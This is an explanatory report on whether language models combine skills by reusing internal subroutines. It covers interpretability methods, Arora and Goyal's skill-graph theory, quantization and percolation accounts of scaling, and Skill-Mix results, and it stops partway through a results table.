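# Whether language models combine skills by reusing internal subroutines

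## What it means for a model to reuse a subroutine

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Many of the questions such a model can answer seem to consist of simpler ones. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person who hadn't memorized the answer would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* whether Haiku also takes these two steps or uses a shortcut.

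A programmer who needs the same calculation in many places writes it once, as a subroutine, and has the rest of the program call it. In a neural network, a subroutine would be a part that does one job, such as finding the state a city is in, and does it for several different tasks. Nobody designs such parts into a language model. If they exist, training produced them, and researchers have to find them by examining the network and altering its internal activity or components, which is called mechanistic interpretability.

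### Three routes from Dallas to Austin

The network might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. If its training text contained this sentence or a similar one, it could have stored "Austin" as the continuation without needing to represent Texas. Such a link is easy to learn for two names that appear together as often as Dallas and Austin do. It would not help with a small town that the training text mentions once, because each town needs its own link.

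The network might instead rely on many partial rules, none of which gives the answer alone. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes such a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic. One neuron in the paper's main model responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Given 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and the small increases add up to the right answer. For the Dallas question, one rule might favour Texan place names whenever "Dallas" has occurred, and another might favour state capitals after the word "capital", so both would raise the score of Austin. The line between this and real two-step reasoning is a little blurry, because a rule that favours everything Texan already carries some information about Texas.

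On the remaining account, the network takes two steps, using parts that also serve other questions. One part gets from Dallas to Texas, and would also help name the governor of the state containing Dallas. Another gets from Texas to Austin, and would also help complete "the capital of Texas is". If x is Dallas, f takes a city to its state, and g takes a state to its capital, then the answer is g(f(x)). *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) uses this notation to separate two kinds of computation. A compositional mechanism works out the intermediate value f(x) and uses it to reach g(f(x)). A direct mechanism goes from x to g(f(x)) with no detectable intermediate value. The direct mechanism may be a memorised link, but it could also be a general mathematical shift that maps a whole class of inputs to their answers.

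These networks are capable of the two-step route. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) proves that a three-layer network can apply three functions in succession in a single pass, with each layer producing the result of one step. The proof shows that suitable parameter settings exist, but whether training on ordinary text ever produces them is an empirical question. The three accounts can also be true together, and for the Dallas prompt Lindsey and colleagues report two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut.

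### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers in a fixed order (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers). At the end, the transformer converts the last token's vector into a score for every token that could come next.

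*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that most later work has adopted. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every part of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Information stays in the stream until a later part cancels it. The stream therefore works as a shared channel through which a part in layer 3 can directly affect one in layer 40.

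Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. In the Dallas sentence, the network has to produce its answer after "is", one word after "Dallas", and only an attention head can bring information about the city to that position. A layer has several heads, which work in parallel and independently add their results to the stream. The MLP block processes each position separately with thousands of neurons, small units that each compute a single number. The term "component" refers to either an attention head or a whole MLP block.

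This design complicates the comparison with computer programs in two ways. First, a standard transformer has no instruction for calling a subroutine; every component runs on every prompt. Finding that a component is active is therefore very weak evidence that the model relies on it, and researchers need to test whether its output affects the answer. Second, the layers run in a fixed order, so a component that maps states to capitals can help with the Dallas question only if it comes after the component that supplies Texas. If the network keeps its knowledge of capitals in early layers, it will need a second copy in later layers for two-step questions. It would then reason in two steps without reusing the first copy, so evidence of a compositional mechanism is not enough to show that the model reuses a subroutine.

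Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so they can't be treated as parts with one job each. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it in very small networks. One of these networks had to fit five items into two dimensions. It kept only the two most important items when all five were usually present at once. When each was rarely present, it stored additional items as directions that were not at right angles to one another. Items stored this way interfere, each slightly triggering its neighbours, but rare items seldom occur together and the network can filter out small disturbances. The researchers were unsure how far this carries over to full-sized models.

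If superposition holds in large models, the natural units are features rather than neurons. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the network's activity that is active only occasionally and often represents a recognisable concept, such as Texas, though the term has no settled definition. Two tasks may depend on the same MLP block but use entirely different features inside it, so a shared block does not by itself show that the tasks reuse a subroutine.

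A circuit is a small subgraph of components, neurons or features that researchers consider causally responsible for some behaviour. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) gives the usual criteria for a good circuit: it should reproduce what the full model does on the task when everything outside the circuit is disabled (faithfulness), contain nothing irrelevant (minimality), and include everything the behaviour needs (completeness).

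Some reuse is undisputed. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives simple examples such as induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. That operation is useful in almost any text. Other components are highly specialized, such as neurons that detect French or parts that store one particular fact. The open question is whether models reuse steps between these extremes, such as "find the state of this city", which have definite content but could be used in many tasks.

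### Switching parts off and copying activity across

Most of the causal evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. One is ablation, in which researchers switch off a part of the model and record what gets worse. Setting the part's output to zero is crude, because zero is an arbitrary value that the rest of the network may never receive in normal use, so many researchers substitute the part's average output over a set of prompts. The average keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what distinguishes them. Nikankin and colleagues tested their arithmetic circuits this way, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over arithmetic prompts and measuring how much of the model's performance remained.

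Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another. In the same work, the researchers ran a model on 21 + 17 and saved its internal activity. They then ran it on 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activity with the saved activity. If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the component carries information that the answer depends on. Ablation can show that the network needs a component, while patching also gives some indication of what the component contributes, because it shows which way the answer moves.

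### Why a correct answer settles so little

Behavioural composition means correct output on a task that combines simpler tasks, whatever happens inside the model. Haiku's answer "Austin" is an example, and all three accounts predict it equally well. Testing more questions can only partly distinguish between them. Success on cities that never appeared in such a sentence during training would be evidence against a memorised link, but partial rules and general shifts can also handle new cases.

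Khandelwal and Pavlick took two-step questions that a model answered correctly, both as a whole and one step at a time, and looked for the intermediate value in the residual stream at each layer. When a version of Meta's Llama 3 had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared clearly in the residual stream. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear. Both tasks have the form g(f(x)), and the model answered both correctly.

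This kind of reading can miss a value that is present in a form the method cannot detect, and it can find a value that plays no part in the answer. For example, "Texas" could appear in the stream only because the model associates it with Dallas, while the answer comes from a memorised link. Khandelwal and Pavlick add interventions to their readings for this reason.

### Tests for a subroutine

Good evidence of reuse must show, at a minimum, that the same part matters in more than one task. Researchers usually check this by finding a circuit for each task and comparing the circuits. They should also check that each circuit is stable within its own task, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) calls consistency. To measure it, Li and Subramani extract a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, collect the parts that occur in at least half of these circuits, and calculate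 what share of a typical example's circuit these parts cover. A part that appears in the circuits for only some examples is a poor candidate for a subroutine, at least if the examples all require the same step.

Recurrence alone proves little, because a part may recur simply since every task needs it. Li and Subramani make this objection to earlier comparisons of circuits, which took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. Removing the part should therefore harm the tasks that need its job and spare those that do not. Any removal does some damage, so they compare it with the removal of a random set of parts of the same size and type:

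necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

They measure specificity, the other half of the requirement, by taking the drop in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is removed and subtracting the average drop on that task when another task's circuit is removed. A gap near zero means that the circuit matters no more to its own task than other circuits do, which is mostly the case in their data for circuits of heads and MLP blocks. The comparison has to be different for a subroutine, because removing it should reduce accuracy on every task that shares the step. Only tasks that don't use the step should be unaffected.

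A third kind of evidence comes from replacing the part's output with another value. If a part supplies Texas, replacing its output with what it produces for Oakland should change the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, as happened when Lindsey and colleagues exchanged Texas features for California ones in Haiku. The answer has to change to the expected alternative, because simply damaging the part can also change the answer.

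An invented example shows why these tests have to be used together. Suppose a model answers two kinds of question about a city, one asking for its state's capital and the other for its state's two-letter abbreviation. Part P keeps the activity at a scale that later layers can handle, part Q finds the state, and part R finds a state's capital. The last column gives the model's answers for Dallas after a researcher replaces each part's activity with its activity from the same question about Oakland.

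| Part | Capital task: accuracy without it | Abbreviation task: accuracy without it | Answers for Dallas after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 95% | 95% | Austin; TX |
| P | 4% | 3% | Austin; TX |
| Q | 8% | 6% | Sacramento; CA |
| R | 7% | 94% | Sacramento; TX |

P and Q recur in both circuits, and the model fails both tasks if either is removed. This isn't enough to show that both are shared subroutines, because removing a component the model needs for everything would have the same effect. On sums such as 47 + 63, the model does as well as before without Q but fails without P. P is needed for everything and does nothing specific to questions about states. Its activity is the same for Dallas as for Oakland, which is why swapping it has no effect. R passes the swap test in the capital task but has no role in the abbreviation task, so these two tasks give no evidence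 that the model reuses it. A question that names Texas and asks for its capital could test whether it does.

Even Q might not be a reused subroutine. A swap also succeeds at an early part that only passes on the name "Oakland". To check for this, one can ask a question that the state does not settle, such as which county the city is in, because swapping the state should not change the answer. Because of superposition, Q could also contain two separate sets of direct links, one from cities to capitals and another from cities to abbreviations, without changing any number in its row.

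Evidence that the part does the same job each time would rule this out. One could copy Q's activity from the abbreviation question about Oakland into the capital question about Dallas. If the model then answered "Sacramento", that would mean Q expresses the state in a form that both tasks can use. A part that fails this demanding test may still contain a subroutine among its features, mixed with other material. The result can therefore depend on whether the researcher divides the network into whole components, neurons or features.

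## The skill-graph theory of Arora and Goyal

Larger language models tend to improve at many skills at about the same time, and also at combining those skills. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to explain both. They considered a mathematical analysis of training too difficult, so their theory doesn't model the network. Instead, they start from how well a model predicts text overall and use a counting argument to derive how well it must do on single skills and on combinations. They conclude that models acquire skill combinations they have never seen by "some internal combinational process". If the argument supports that conclusion, it is a reason to expect shared parts inside the network.

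### Skills, texts and questions

The theory treats language as a very large collection of text pieces, each from a paragraph to a few pages long. Understanding a piece requires certain skills. Arora and Goyal don't list the skills or define them further, but they give an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Working out who "they" are takes pronoun resolution, but also a grasp of "because" and some knowledge of councils, permits and demonstrations.

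The skill graph has skills on one side and text pieces on the other, with a line between each text and every skill it needs. In the basic version, every text needs exactly k skills, drawn independently at random from the full set, and an unknown process turns those skills into the text. The random draw is meant to reflect that a text with an ambiguous pronoun can be about almost anything, so it could need almost any other skills. The paper later allows some skills and texts to be more common than others, and allows a corpus to contain several clusters (newspapers, science, code) that share one set of skills.

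Multiple-choice questions, which Arora and Goyal call cloze questions, test whether a model has understood a text. The question for Winograd's sentence could be "Who feared violence?", with the councilmen and the demonstrators as options. A second unknown process generates these questions and may tailor them to the model. The training text contains no such questions.

Arora and Goyal connect the questions to cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training reduces. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that followed. Some loss is unavoidable, because people can continue most sentences in several ways. The remainder, called excess cross-entropy, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. In the councilmen example a human reader is certain of the answer, so a model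 that gives each of the two options a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, all of it excess.

The theory then assumes that a model's average loss on the questions stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess cross-entropy on ordinary text. Arora and Goyal call this the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption and offer only partial support for it. They prove that wherever the excess is ε, there is a two-option question the model answers wrongly with probability at most √(2ε). But the question is artificial (is the next word in this list or in that one?), and the square root makes the bound loose. An excess of 0.02 allows an error probability of 0.2. The proof gives no reason to think that errors on natural questions, such as who feared violence, would follow the loss even this closely.

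What makes the excess fall is scale. Arora and Goyal take this from the scaling law for the Chinchilla models, an empirical formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.61 stands for the unavoidable part. A tenfold increase in both N and D roughly halves the rest.

Competence on a skill is one minus the model's expected loss on the questions in a random text that needs that skill. Competence on a k′-tuple, a combination of k′ skills, is defined the same way for texts that need all k′ of them. A wrong answer counts against every skill the text needs and every combination of those skills, even if only one skill was weak. One mistake on a text that needs five skills lowers competence on all five and on all ten pairs. Arora and Goyal accept this harsh rule because it lets them avoid defining what it means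 to combine skills. Competence on a pair therefore measures success on texts that need both skills, but not how the two interact.

### From errors on texts to errors on skills

A model makes a mistake on a text if its total loss on that text's questions is at least 1/2. If the average loss is δ, the model can make mistakes on at most a fraction 2δ of texts. Arora and Goyal call the texts with mistakes the error set and use θ for the fraction of texts in it.

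A model that is wrong on 10% of texts may fail much more often on some skills than on others, even if texts draw their skills at random. Each skill would fail on about 10% of its texts if errors fell on texts without regard to their skills. But the model learned from text with the same underlying skill graph, so its errors may depend on the graph in unknown ways. Suppose there are 100 skills and each text needs eight. Each skill then occurs in about 8% of texts, so a model that is wrong on 10% of texts could be wrong on every text that needs irony. Counting the lines in the graph shows only that the average failure rate over equally common skills is 10%.

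Theorem 8 in the paper limits the unevenness. Let α be a fraction of skills for which one is willing to have no guarantee, and let β be a multiple larger than 1. If α and β satisfy the condition below, then at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have at most a fraction βθ of their texts in the error set, whichever texts make up that set. Written compactly, the condition is:

kθ · KL(βα‖α) > H(θ)

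Here H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability p differs from one that lands heads with probability q.

The proof shows that a sufficiently harmful error set almost certainly doesn't exist. With N texts in total, a given error set has kθN lines to skills. If a given group contains a fraction α of the skills, each line lands in it with probability α, so the group should receive about a fraction α of the lines. To break the guarantee, it would have to receive a fraction βα, and the probability of that is about 2^(−kθN·KL(βα‖α)). There are about 2^(H(θ)N) possible error sets. When the condition holds, the probability is small enough that the expected number of harmful sets is close to zero, even with so many possible sets. The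 number of possible groups matters little because there are far fewer skills than texts.

Arora and Goyal present their results as curves; the figures below are this report's own arithmetic from their condition. With a million texts, a thousand skills, θ = 0.1, k = 8, α = 0.2 and β = 3.1, there are about 2^469,000 possible error sets and 2^722 groups of skills. The probability that a given combination of error set and skill group breaks the guarantee is about 2^(−483,000), so the expected number of combinations that break it is roughly 2^(−13,400). The smallest β that satisfies the condition is about 3.1, which means at least 80% of skills have at most about 31% of their texts in the error set.

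| Skills per text (k) | Smallest β, for θ = 0.1 and α = 0.2 | Failure rate that at least 80% of skills stay within |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | no guarantee from the theorem |
| 4 | 4.0 | 40% |
| 8 | 3.1 | 31% |
| 16 | 2.4 | 24% |

The fixed average failure rate of 10% is enough, without any random graph theory, to show that at most a fifth of the skills fail on more than 50% of their texts. If more did, the average would be above 10%. At k = 8, the theorem lowers that 50% to 31%.

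More skills per text make the guarantee stronger because a model's errors are then harder to concentrate on any one group of skills. A text that needs eight skills has 1.6 on average from any given fifth of the skills, and only about 6% of texts have four or more. A model that is wrong on a tenth of all texts does the most damage to that fifth by failing on the texts with the most skills from it. Even those texts average only about 3.7 of their eight skills from that fifth, so more than half of the damage falls on other skills. Working through this worst case exactly gives 23%, so the theorem's 31% is somewhat higher than it needs to be.

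Arora and Goyal predict that if college-level text needs more skills per piece (a higher k) than primary-school text, training on it should produce broader competence at equal loss. They say this fits experts' intuition, but they know of no scaling study that separates texts by quality.

### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal extend the theorem from single skills to pairs by joining texts. They shuffle the test texts, join them in twos, keep all the questions, and count a joined piece as wrong if the model makes a mistake in either half. If the model gets a fraction θ of the single texts wrong, it gets at most a fraction 2θ of the joined pieces wrong. Each joined piece needs 2k random skills, which can be treated as k random pairs, so the theorem applies again with pairs in place of skills and 2θ in place of θ.

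If scaling halves the loss, the fraction of wrong joined pieces returns to its old value θ, so the guarantee for pairs of skills matches the earlier guarantee for single skills. Corollary 13 generalizes this to any k′. When the loss falls by a factor of k′, the guarantee for k′-tuples matches the earlier one for single skills. In the example above, a model that is wrong on 10% of texts has a failure rate of at most 31% on at least 80% of skills. After tenfold scaling, it is wrong on about 5% of texts, and the 31% and 80% figures hold for pairs of skills. After another tenfold increase, they hold for combinations of four.

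Joining two texts adds no question that requires skills from both. The guarantee therefore covers pairs of skills that a single text needs together only if each pair comes from one of the original texts, which is possible whenever k is even. If the pairs span the two texts, success shows only that the model handled two separate texts.

The paper illustrates this with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at individual skills after training on 10^10 tokens, roughly the amount used for models like GPT-2. Scaling up to a larger model trained on 10^13 tokens takes three tenfold increases, each of which halves the loss, so the larger model should be proficient in most 8-tuples of skills. Its training data cannot contain most of them. There are 10^32 ordered ways to choose eight skills from 10,000, or about 2.5 × 10^27 if order doesn't matter. A corpus of 10^13 tokens contains at most 10^13 texts.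 Even if each text needed 16 skills, and so contained 12,870 different sets of eight, the corpus would cover about 10^17 sets, or one in twenty billion (again this report's own arithmetic, which overstates the coverage).

Arora and Goyal compare this with Noam Chomsky's poverty of the stimulus, the observation that children combine linguistic structures in ways for which they have had too little evidence. They also use it to argue against the view that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training text.

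### Does this show that parts combine inside the model?

The nodes of the graph are skills and texts, and the derivation doesn't refer to any part of a network. The theorem holds for every error set of a given size, so the same guarantee applies to any predictor with the same loss on the questions, whether it is a transformer that passes intermediate values between shared parts, a large collection of partial rules, or a person.

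No model has anywhere near 10^27 parameters, so a network that is competent on most 8-tuples can't have a separate memory for each. What it has learned must serve many combinations, which is a real but limited reason to expect sharing. However, the shared parts need not be subroutines. For instance, a model could answer Winograd's question using a rule that associates refusing permits with fearing trouble, without resolving a pronoun or understanding "because". Under the theory, it would still count as having both skills. A few million such rules, each useful in many texts, could make a model competent on an enormous number of tuples.

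Even the weaker claim, that models handle combinations absent from their training text, depends on the theory's assumptions. The most doubtful is probably that the skills in a text are drawn independently. In real text, certain skills usually appear together. Recipes, for example, combine quantities, instructions and knowledge of food, but rarely involve law. If most text uses a limited set of common combinations, a model can reach a low loss having seen nearly all the combinations that matter. Dividing the corpus into clusters doesn't remove the problem, because the theory still assumes independent draws within each cluster.

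The argument therefore depends mostly on the scaling laws, which describe loss on text the model has not seen. If almost every text contains a new combination of skills, as the random draw implies, then low loss on unseen text already means success on new combinations. The theorem shows that this success must be spread fairly evenly over skills and tuples, but it assumes the success itself. Arora and Goyal acknowledge this, describing the scaling laws as quantifying a powerful bias in how models learn, which lets them avoid explaining the mechanism. They also accept that a law for the overall loss can't predict how quickly loss falls within a cluster, so a model might improve mostly on everyday text and very little on mathematics.

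The theory relies on the cloze assumption to connect low loss to understanding. Without it, a model could reduce its excess cross-entropy by getting better at predicting formatting or stock phrases, while its answers about who feared violence stayed the same. The theory also covers only text from the same distribution as the training data. Benchmarks such as Skill-Mix, which has models write short texts using randomly chosen sets of skills, test more directly whether models can handle unfamiliar combinations.

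### Adding a learning process to the graph

Arora and Goyal reason from the loss at the end of training. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) keeps their graph but adds an account of how a learner acquires the skills, based on error-correcting codes. A decoder for such a code recovers missing symbols one at a time, each from an equation in which it is the only unknown left. Similarly, the learner picks up a skill from a text if it already has every other skill in that text.

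Suppose one text requires only pronoun resolution, a second requires pronoun resolution and causality, and a third requires causality and irony. The learner acquires the three skills in that order. Without the first text it would acquire none of them, because the other two each contain two unknown skills. In a large random graph, the process soon stalls if there are too few texts per skill, but above a threshold ratio it continues until the learner has most of the skills.

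The same work then connects learned skills in a second graph and uses percolation theory to find when most of them form a single cluster. Percolation theory studies what happens as one adds random connections between points. At first the clusters are small and separate. Past a critical density of connections, many of them merge quite suddenly into one giant component that contains a large share of the points.

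Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, build on this but separate concepts from skills. In their version, a model learns concepts from texts by the step-by-step process above and acquires skills from those concepts. Advanced skills also require certain simpler ones. Two skills at the same level become connected if enough different pairs of concepts bring them together in the training text and the model has the prerequisites for both. A model trained with more computing power sees more such pairs, until a giant component forms and the model can suddenly combine most of the skills at that level. Tasks that need skills from several levels would improve in several jumps, with plateaus between them. Nayak and Varshney also derive the Chinchilla rule, which Arora and Goyal had assumed, that model and dataset should grow in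 proportion.

Arora and Goyal's theory therefore predicts that the number of skills a model can combine grows gradually as its loss falls, while the percolation accounts predict a sharp transition.

To get from connected skills to unseen combinations, Nayak and Varshney assume that if the training text combines skill A with skill B often enough, and B with C, the model can also combine A with C. One would expect this if each skill had one internal part that could work with many others. A network with one shortcut for A with B and another for B with C would have no way to combine A with C. Shared subroutines could therefore explain the property that the theory assumes. A direct test of the assumption would be to train a model on the first two combinations and try it on the third.

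*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies the idea to transformers trained on a formal language, an artificial language whose rules the researchers know. It proposes using the word "emergence" only when performance improves suddenly on several tasks at once and the model learns some precise structure in the data at that moment. The reasoning is that tasks that improve together probably share a structure the model has just learned. Joint improvement is therefore better evidence of something shared than high accuracy on any one task. However, the shared structure is in the data, and a network could learn it as one part or as several copies that form at about the same time.

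### Discrete units inside the network

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, do make a claim about the inside of the network. They suggest that a model learns discrete units called quanta, each an "indivisible computational module" that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or provides some other basic skill. In their account, a network either has a quantum or doesn't, it learns the most useful ones first, and a larger network learns more of them.

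Third, they hypothesize that the frequencies with which the quanta help with prediction follow a power law. If the n-th most useful quantum helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to n^−(a+1), for some positive a, then a model that has learned the first n quanta has a remaining loss proportional to n^−a. Many abrupt gains, each too small to notice in the total loss, add up to the smooth curve that researchers observe.

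Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task in which this happens. Each input contains a label for one of 500 subtasks and a string of 100 bits, and the network has to determine whether the sum of three of those bits is odd or even. Each subtask uses its own three bits, and some subtasks are much more common than others. Small networks learned each subtask rather abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly. This shows that discrete learning can produce a smooth scaling law. It isn't evidence of reuse across tasks, because every input belongs to a single subtask and the theory treats each subtask as needing its own quantum.

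The pattern is less clear in real language. In the Pythia models, a family of transformers of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, and only some tokens showed a single sharp drop. Michaud and colleagues interpret the gradual cases as predictions that depend on several quanta. They concede that learning might not be discrete at all and say that universal discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

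Michaud and colleagues also used gradients to look for quanta in the smallest Pythia model. A prediction's gradient measures how a small change in each parameter would affect its loss. If two predictions use the same module, their gradients should be similar for that module's parameters. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, and sorted them into 400 clusters by gradient similarity. Many clusters reflected a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Cluster sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 the theory predicted, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Most clusters consisted of predictions of the same token, which could make their gradients similar even without a shared module. The researchers acknowledge that the clusters give no mechanistic understanding. Showing that a cluster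 corresponds to a part of the network would require finding that part and switching it off.

Later work has questioned the scaling argument. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which shares three authors with the quantization model paper, reports that the quantization model predicts quite accurately how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper compares this model with a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. The domino model predicts equal exponents for size and training steps, which seems to fit published results better, although the paper doesn't claim that the domino model describes scaling fully.

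Scaling laws may not require power-law frequencies. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trains models on random walks through random graphs, one of them with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges. Neither the nodes nor the steps between them have power-law frequencies, so a power law in the loss would need another source. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* explains scaling without discrete skills. Part of the loss comes from interference between features in superposition, which shrinks as the network gets wider. Another part shrinks with depth, mainly because additional layers average out one another's errors. If that is most of what depth does, a smooth scaling curve is little evidence that each layer computes the next step in a chain. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* tries to reconcile the two accounts by deriving both discrete quanta and a smooth alternative from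 one model of the data.

None of this work rules out reusable units, because networks could have them even if this explanation of the scaling curve is wrong. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) study the units themselves in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* and drop the assumption that quanta are independent. In their version, one quantum can use another's output as its input, and it becomes easier to learn once the other has been learned. They cite *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Emmy Liu and colleagues, 2026) for evidence that language models learn component tasks before composite ones. That order fits reuse, but a model might also learn the component tasks first just because they are simpler.

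Minniti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to turn numerals into English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". They used its training history to recover 13 candidate quanta and built a smaller model out of them. This model chose the same next word as the transformer in 84.7% of cases. Its performance fell substantially when they deleted or replaced the messages between its quanta, so it does rely on passing results from one quantum to another. The researchers say they still have to check whether the transformer does the same. They have not tried the method on natural language or on large models.

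The original transformer did worst on numbers with zeros inside them, such as 3002. The researchers then wrote a short program for naming numbers, trained a model with the program's structure, and used that model's internal messages as additional training targets for an ordinary ten-layer transformer. Accuracy on these numbers rose from 61.7% to 89.0%. Evidently, training on examples alone had not taught the transformer a procedure that worked as well.

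In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues trained small networks on pairs of logical tasks in which the answer to a "child" task depended on the answer to a "parent" task. They kept the functions the same but varied how often each kind of question appeared, which changed how useful it was to learn reuse. When child questions were only 1.1 times as frequent as parent questions, the networks learned the parents first, as one would expect if they built the child on the parent. When child questions were five times as frequent, the networks learned most of the children first, and their loss looked more like that of a network learning each child directly. The researchers infer from the order of learning and the loss curves that these networks learned to bypass the parent tasks, but they did not trace the computation inside the networks. If the same holds for language models, a direct mechanism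 may be most likely for common questions, such as the one about Dallas, while rarer questions of the same form could depend more on shared steps.

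## Tests of whether models combine skills they have not seen combined

Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that a large model can handle combinations of skills that never occurred together in its training text. Researchers can test this from outputs alone by setting a task that needs an unfamiliar combination and grading the answer. In such tests, GPT-4 could work five unrelated skills into a few sentences on an odd topic, but smaller models that had mastered two simple operations almost always failed when they had to apply one after the other.

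### Skill-Mix

*SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include Arora and Goyal, presents a test designed around the theory. It uses 101 language skills from textbooks on logic, rhetoric and theory of mind. Each skill had a Wikipedia entry or listing, so any current model's training data would have included it. The test also uses 100 topics, such as sewing and dueling, whose names make up about one word in a million. These topics are common enough for a model to have learned about them, but rare enough that few texts combine them with any particular skills.

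Each test item consists of k skills and one topic, all drawn at random. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example, and the model must write a short text on the topic that shows all k skills. The model may then revise its answer. A second model (GPT-4 or LLaMA-2-70B-Chat) grades the result, and people check a sample of the grades. The text earns one point for each skill, one for staying on topic, one for making sense and one for keeping to the length limit.

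One item asked for at most two sentences about sewing that used modus ponens, a red herring and a metaphor. The answer compared stitches to notes in a symphony and then changed the subject to birdsong. It earned the points for the metaphor and the red herring but none for modus ponens, because it had an "if" and a "then" but drew no conclusion. The task is hard for people too. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average for each item with four skills.

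Most models failed at k = 3. GPT-4 ranked highest and still produced correct answers "with reasonable probability" at k = 5. Several models that had overtaken LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a public leaderboard did worse than it on Skill-Mix, which made Yu and colleagues suspect that the models' developers had trained them for the leaderboard. The ranking is now out of date because all these models are from 2023, but the argument about novelty has held up better.

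That argument relies on counting combinations. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, and nearly 8 billion ways to choose five skills and a topic. But how many of these combinations are missing from the training text depends on how common the skills are. As an invented example, suppose a corpus has a trillion short passages, a topic occurs in one passage per million, and each skill occurs independently in one passage in 50. The expected number of passages with a given topic and five given skills is then about 0.003, so the corpus contains only about one combination in 300. If each skill occurred in one passage in ten, the expected number would be ten, and almost no combination would be new. Yu and colleagues found 17 of their skills to be rather frequent in web text. They recommend leaving these skills out, which made the test much harder for most models.

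An estimate of this kind sets a minimum for the share of a model's successes that must involve new combinations. If the training text covered at most 12% of combinations and a model succeeded on 20%, at least 40% of its successes would involve combinations it had never seen. For GPT-4, Yu and colleagues put the share at a third or more at k = 5, and at more than half at k = 6. They found no similar evidence for any other model. They present the result as a sign that GPT-4 was more than a "stochastic parrot", a critical term for a system that only repeats patterns from its training text.

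The estimate relies on assumptions about training text that OpenAI has not released. Also, a combination counts as new if no text contains all five skills and the topic, even if many texts contain four of the five. Still, GPT-4 probably didn't copy most of its correct answers at k = 6, and a store of memorised combinations can't explain them.

The skills in a Skill-Mix item rarely depend on one another. A writer can put a metaphor and a red herring in the same sentence without using the result of one to produce the other. In the Dallas question, by contrast, the second step depends on the result of the first. Skill-Mix therefore measures how many requirements a model can satisfy at once, which is closer to Arora and Goyal's notion of a skill combination than to g(f(x)).

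### Learning to combine from examples

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested whether smaller models can learn to combine skills by training on examples. They had GPT-4 write Skill-Mix answers that combined one, two or three skills, and kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on these answers, continuing the models' training on this small, specialised dataset.

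The texts that combined two or three skills used only 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48, which included logic, common sense and theory of mind, were held out for testing. The single-skill texts drew on all 101 skills, so the models had practised the held-out skills one at a time, but never in combination. The paper nevertheless describes the held-out skills as absent from fine-tuning.

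The table gives the share of LLaMA-2's answers that earned full marks on held-out skills and topics.

| Texts used for fine-tuning | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One skill each | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One, two or three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

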